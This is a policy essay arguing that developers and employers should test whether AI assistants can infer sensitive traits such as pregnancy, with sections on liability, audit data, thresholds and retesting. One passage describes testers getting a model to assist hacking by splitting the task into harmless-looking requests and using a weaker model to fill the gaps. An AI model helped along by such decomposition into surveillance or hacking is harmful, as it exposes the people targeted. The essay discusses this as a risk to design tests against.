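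The objection does count against a law that would require developers to make models incapable of sensitive inference. Such a model would be worse at ordinary work, and perhaps at noticing that someone is in danger. Testing does not require developers to remove this ability. The employer only needs to know whether this assistant can identify pregnant employees from these records.

### Whether rules on use and harm are enough

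The American privacy scholar Daniel Solove makes a more serious objection to special rules for sensitive information. In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), he argues that lists of sensitive data no longer work, because almost any personal data can reveal something sensitive through inference. He concludes that privacy law should focus on how organisations use data and on the resulting harm and risk. On this view, a government should punish an employer that passes over pregnant women and worry less about what the employer's AI assistant could infer.

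A ban on discrimination still applies when models change, but someone has to discover the discrimination. Zeide (2024), in *Privacy Loss and Harm in an Era of Inference*, discusses a related proposal by the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone to hold companies strictly liable for consequences such as discrimination or financial loss, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. Cofone would also let people sue over the exploitation of their information without showing further injury. Zeide points out that liability works badly when software filters which jobs, loans or courses people see, because they may never know what they missed. She suggests that preventing such harm may require stronger measures in advance.

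American courts may also refuse to hear a case until an inference has caused visible damage. TransUnion, a credit agency, wrongly marked thousands of people as possible terrorists because their names resembled names on a government list. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that 6,332 of the 8,185 people in the case could not claim damages for being marked this way, because TransUnion had not sent their reports to anyone else. An employee whom the assistant wrongly flags as pregnant could face the same difficulty unless she can show that a manager acted on the flag.

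Solove's argument partly supports testing. He wants the law to respond to risk as well as harm, and the employer cannot estimate the risk that managers will misuse pregnancy predictions without knowing whether the assistant can make them. His criticism applies most strongly to a duty to test for a fixed list of traits regardless of the setting.

Relying on liability alone would also give organisations a reason not to test. An employer that discovers its assistant can predict pregnancy will find it harder to defend itself later than one that never checked and can say it didn't know. A legal duty to test would remove the advantage of not checking.

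### Sensitive data in the audit itself

To test whether an assistant can infer a trait, an assessor needs people who have that trait, so every audit creates a small collection of sensitive records. If each large employer had to keep a list of staff who had been pregnant, the audits might do more harm than the assistants they test.

The risk is clearest when people test models on whatever data they can find. *The frightening future i.e. present of AI surveillance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ran Claude on leaked search histories. Claude inferred from one person's searches about Catholic relics and gay male models that the person had inner struggles. A commenter objected that this relied on a stereotype, since the searches could have come from a gay Catholic with no such struggles. A test of this kind exposes people who never agreed to it, and nobody can check whether the inference is correct.

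A proper audit can be much smaller and safer. The employer's test described earlier needs records only from 200 people who agree to donate them, not from the whole staff. The EU's AI Act provides a precedent for such an exception. It allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias if other data would not be adequate, provided they restrict access and delete the data afterwards. A law on inference tests could set the same conditions.

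This does not fully answer the objection for rare traits or small organisations. A company of 60 people will not find 40 former employees who were pregnant, and anyone who read the records could recognise the few it did find. It would be better for a regulator or university to hold a shared set of donated workplace records, which neither employers nor developers could open, and run tests on request. The records would need replacing from time to time, in case models had learned the answers.

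### Published results and downloadable models

A prejudiced manager would learn what to try from a public report that an assistant can infer religion from expense claims. Ogbogu wants audits to be public, so the proposal has to deal with this risk. One way is to publish the scores but share the successful prompts and methods only with the regulator. Anthropic already publishes its risk reports with some passages redacted, and Staab and colleagues told four AI companies about their findings before publishing their work on Reddit users.

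Keeping the results of inference tests secret would protect people less than secrecy does in computer security, where a company can usually fix a flaw before attackers learn about it. A manager can ask an AI assistant which employees might be pregnant without reading any published research. Employees have no easy way to find out what the assistant can infer, so they gain more from publication than a curious manager does.

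People can also download some models and run them privately, without the developer's filters or monitoring. A duty on organisations cannot stop a stalker from misusing a model this way, but it would still require an employer to test its assistant, whether the employer rented the model or downloaded it. Developers should take particular care to test downloadable models before release, because they cannot recall the copies.

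Restricting only the best models would leave another gap, because people can combine a restricted model with an unrestricted one. The security testers Trajectory Labs got Fable 5.1 to help with hacking in four sessions by splitting the work into harmless-looking requests and using a weaker model to supply the missing steps. Someone could similarly ask a strong model which habits commonly change in early pregnancy, then have an unrestricted model check a colleague's messages for those changes. Testing each model separately could miss this, so at least some tests should let the assessor use both.

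### Inferences that protect people

Some organisations draw sensitive inferences for good reasons. OpenAI applies stricter rules on sexual content, self-harm and other subjects to users who are "known or predicted to be under 18". Asking everyone for identification would be more intrusive than predicting age from how they use the service. But an adult mistaken for a minor may have to submit a photograph or an identity document to correct the error.

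Investigators have also inferred race to uncover discrimination. American lenders generally may not ask car loan applicants about their race, so regulators cannot directly compare the interest rates that different groups pay. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has instead estimated borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses. In 2013 it used such estimates in a case against the lender Ally, which agreed to pay $98 million over claims that minority borrowers had paid more. Critics argued that the method put too many people in minority groups. A rule against inferring race would have made the alleged discrimination harder to find. Testing the method's accuracy would have helped both sides.

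Zeide describes a harder case, in which schools monitor pupils' reading and writing for signs of self-harm or violence. The aim is good, but pupils who know the school is watching may stop reading about depression or sexuality. A high score on an inference test would not settle whether the school should do this, but the monitoring would be much harder to justify if most of the pupils it flagged were in no danger.

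Ohm recalls that libertarian commentators reacted angrily when he suggested regulating harmful inferences a decade earlier. They were partly right because, as Solow-Niederman acknowledges, inference can advance science as well as cause harm. A researcher who discovers from shopping records that a medicine causes birth defects has to infer who was pregnant. This is a good argument against a general ban on sensitive inferences, but a duty to test would still permit such research. Testing would also give people who rely on protective inferences a better idea of how often those inferences are wrong.

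### Who should test, and for what

The developer and the organisation that uses the system should each have a duty to test, because each can test something the other cannot. The developer can test the model without its refusals, and thousands of customers can use the results. The developer should publish scores for common traits, identification and linkage, with and without web search, and compare them with what a person could infer from the same material.

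The employer should test the assistant on the kinds of records it reads. The model's developer cannot know that this employer's expense claims include taxi receipts with street addresses. Often a third company builds the assistant from the developer's model and sells it to employers. That company could test the assistant on typical calendars and messages once for all its customers, so each employer would only need to check what is unusual about its own records.

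A sensible law would require inference tests from organisations with power over the people concerned, such as employers, insurers, schools, landlords and public agencies, when their systems read records about many people. It would not apply to someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a friend's emails. A threshold of 1,000 people would be arbitrary but easy to apply, and smaller organisations could rely on their suppliers' test results. The duty should still cover small organisations with especially sensitive records, such as a clinic or a refuge.

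The law could set a minimum list of traits, such as those in Article 9 of the GDPR plus pregnancy, debt and the authorship of anonymous complaints. The organisation would then add anything else that people in its setting would reasonably expect to keep from the recipient. For a landlord, this might include a tenant's immigration status.

### Setting a threshold

An accuracy threshold would be useless, because for a rare trait even an assistant that never flagged anyone would score highly. A threshold based on the gain over the base rate could exclude common traits. If the law applied only when a system's guesses were right at least five times as often as random ones, even a perfect system would fall outside it for any trait that more than a fifth of people have. For example, if half the staff followed a religion, a system that identified every follower without error would be right only twice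 as often as random guessing, so the law would not apply.

Doctors have a measure that avoids this problem. The likelihood ratio of a diagnostic test compares how often it is positive in people who have a disease with how often it is positive in people who do not. For the employer's assistant,

likelihood ratio = share of pregnant employees flagged ÷ share of other employees flagged.

The assistant flagged 90 per cent of pregnant employees and 5 per cent of the others, a ratio of 18. The better model flagged the same share of pregnant employees but only 0.5 per cent of the others, a ratio of 180. These ratios don't depend on how many of the staff are pregnant, so a regulator could apply the same threshold to rare and common traits.

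Doctors often treat a likelihood ratio above 10 as strong evidence, and a regulator could start with 10 as its threshold. In a workforce where 2 per cent are pregnant, a ratio of 10 means that about one in six flagged employees is pregnant. A threshold of 10 may be too lenient for a trait that could get someone attacked or deported, so the threshold should be lower where the harm is worse.

The planned test with 40 pregnant women and 160 others shows how this would work. If the assistant's list of 40 names includes 30 of the pregnant women, it has flagged 75 per cent of them and 6.25 per cent of the others, a ratio of 12. The employer would then have to either justify the inference, or add controls and test again. If the list includes 13 of the pregnant women, there is good evidence of a leak, but the ratio is only 1.9. The employer could record the result, carry on and watch for an increase.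 Samples this small leave a wide margin of error, so a result just below the threshold should lead to a larger test rather than a pass.

### Keeping a record

The record should let someone else repeat the test. It should include the model and its version, the reasoning setting, the tools, the kinds of records and the period they cover, the exact questions, and the number of attempts. It should also include how often the assistant refused, the precision, recall and false flags for each relevant group, the controls the employer chose, and how the assistant performed with them in place. It should not contain the volunteers' names or the assistant's guesses about them.

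Only an independent reviewer and the regulator need to see everything. Staff should get a plain-language page explaining, for example, that managers can no longer use the assistant to search messages and expense claims because it could identify most pregnant employees from them. This would be more informative than the usual notice, which lists the records but not what can be inferred from them.

### When to test again

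An employer should retest when it adopts a new model, even if it has collected no new data. Lermen and colleagues identified far more people from the same accounts when they used a better method, and an organisation that runs a review only when it collects new data or changes someone's permissions would have missed the difference. European law already requires organisations to review their data protection impact assessments when the risk changes, but an employer that has not tested its new model won't know whether it has.

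New models also appear often. Between 1 September and 17 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published system cards for five major releases. A full audit after each one would be excessive, but the employer can rerun the test on its 200 donated records each time. If the assistant costs ten cents per person, each run costs about $20 plus the assessor's time. The employer would need a full audit only if the score rose noticeably or crossed the threshold.

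This works only if the employer knows when the model changes. Suppliers sometimes update a model without changing the product's name, so the law should require them to give customers notice and, where possible, time to test before the switch. The retest should cover refusals as well as ability, because a newer model may refuse surveillance requests less often, as the scores for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 suggest.

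The employer should also test again when it gives the assistant web search, a longer memory or a higher reasoning setting, when it connects a new source of records, or when a new group of people can see the answers. It should repeat the test once a year as well, because people discover better ways to use old models and new information appears on the web. If someone makes a credible complaint about an inference, the employer should test that inference immediately.

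The duty should extend to records that nobody uses any more. Software in 2019 may have been able to infer little from an archive of that year's messages, but a model that the employer installs next year could infer much more. If the new model can infer from the archive who was pregnant, the employer has to control access to information it didn't know it had, or delete messages it no longer needs.
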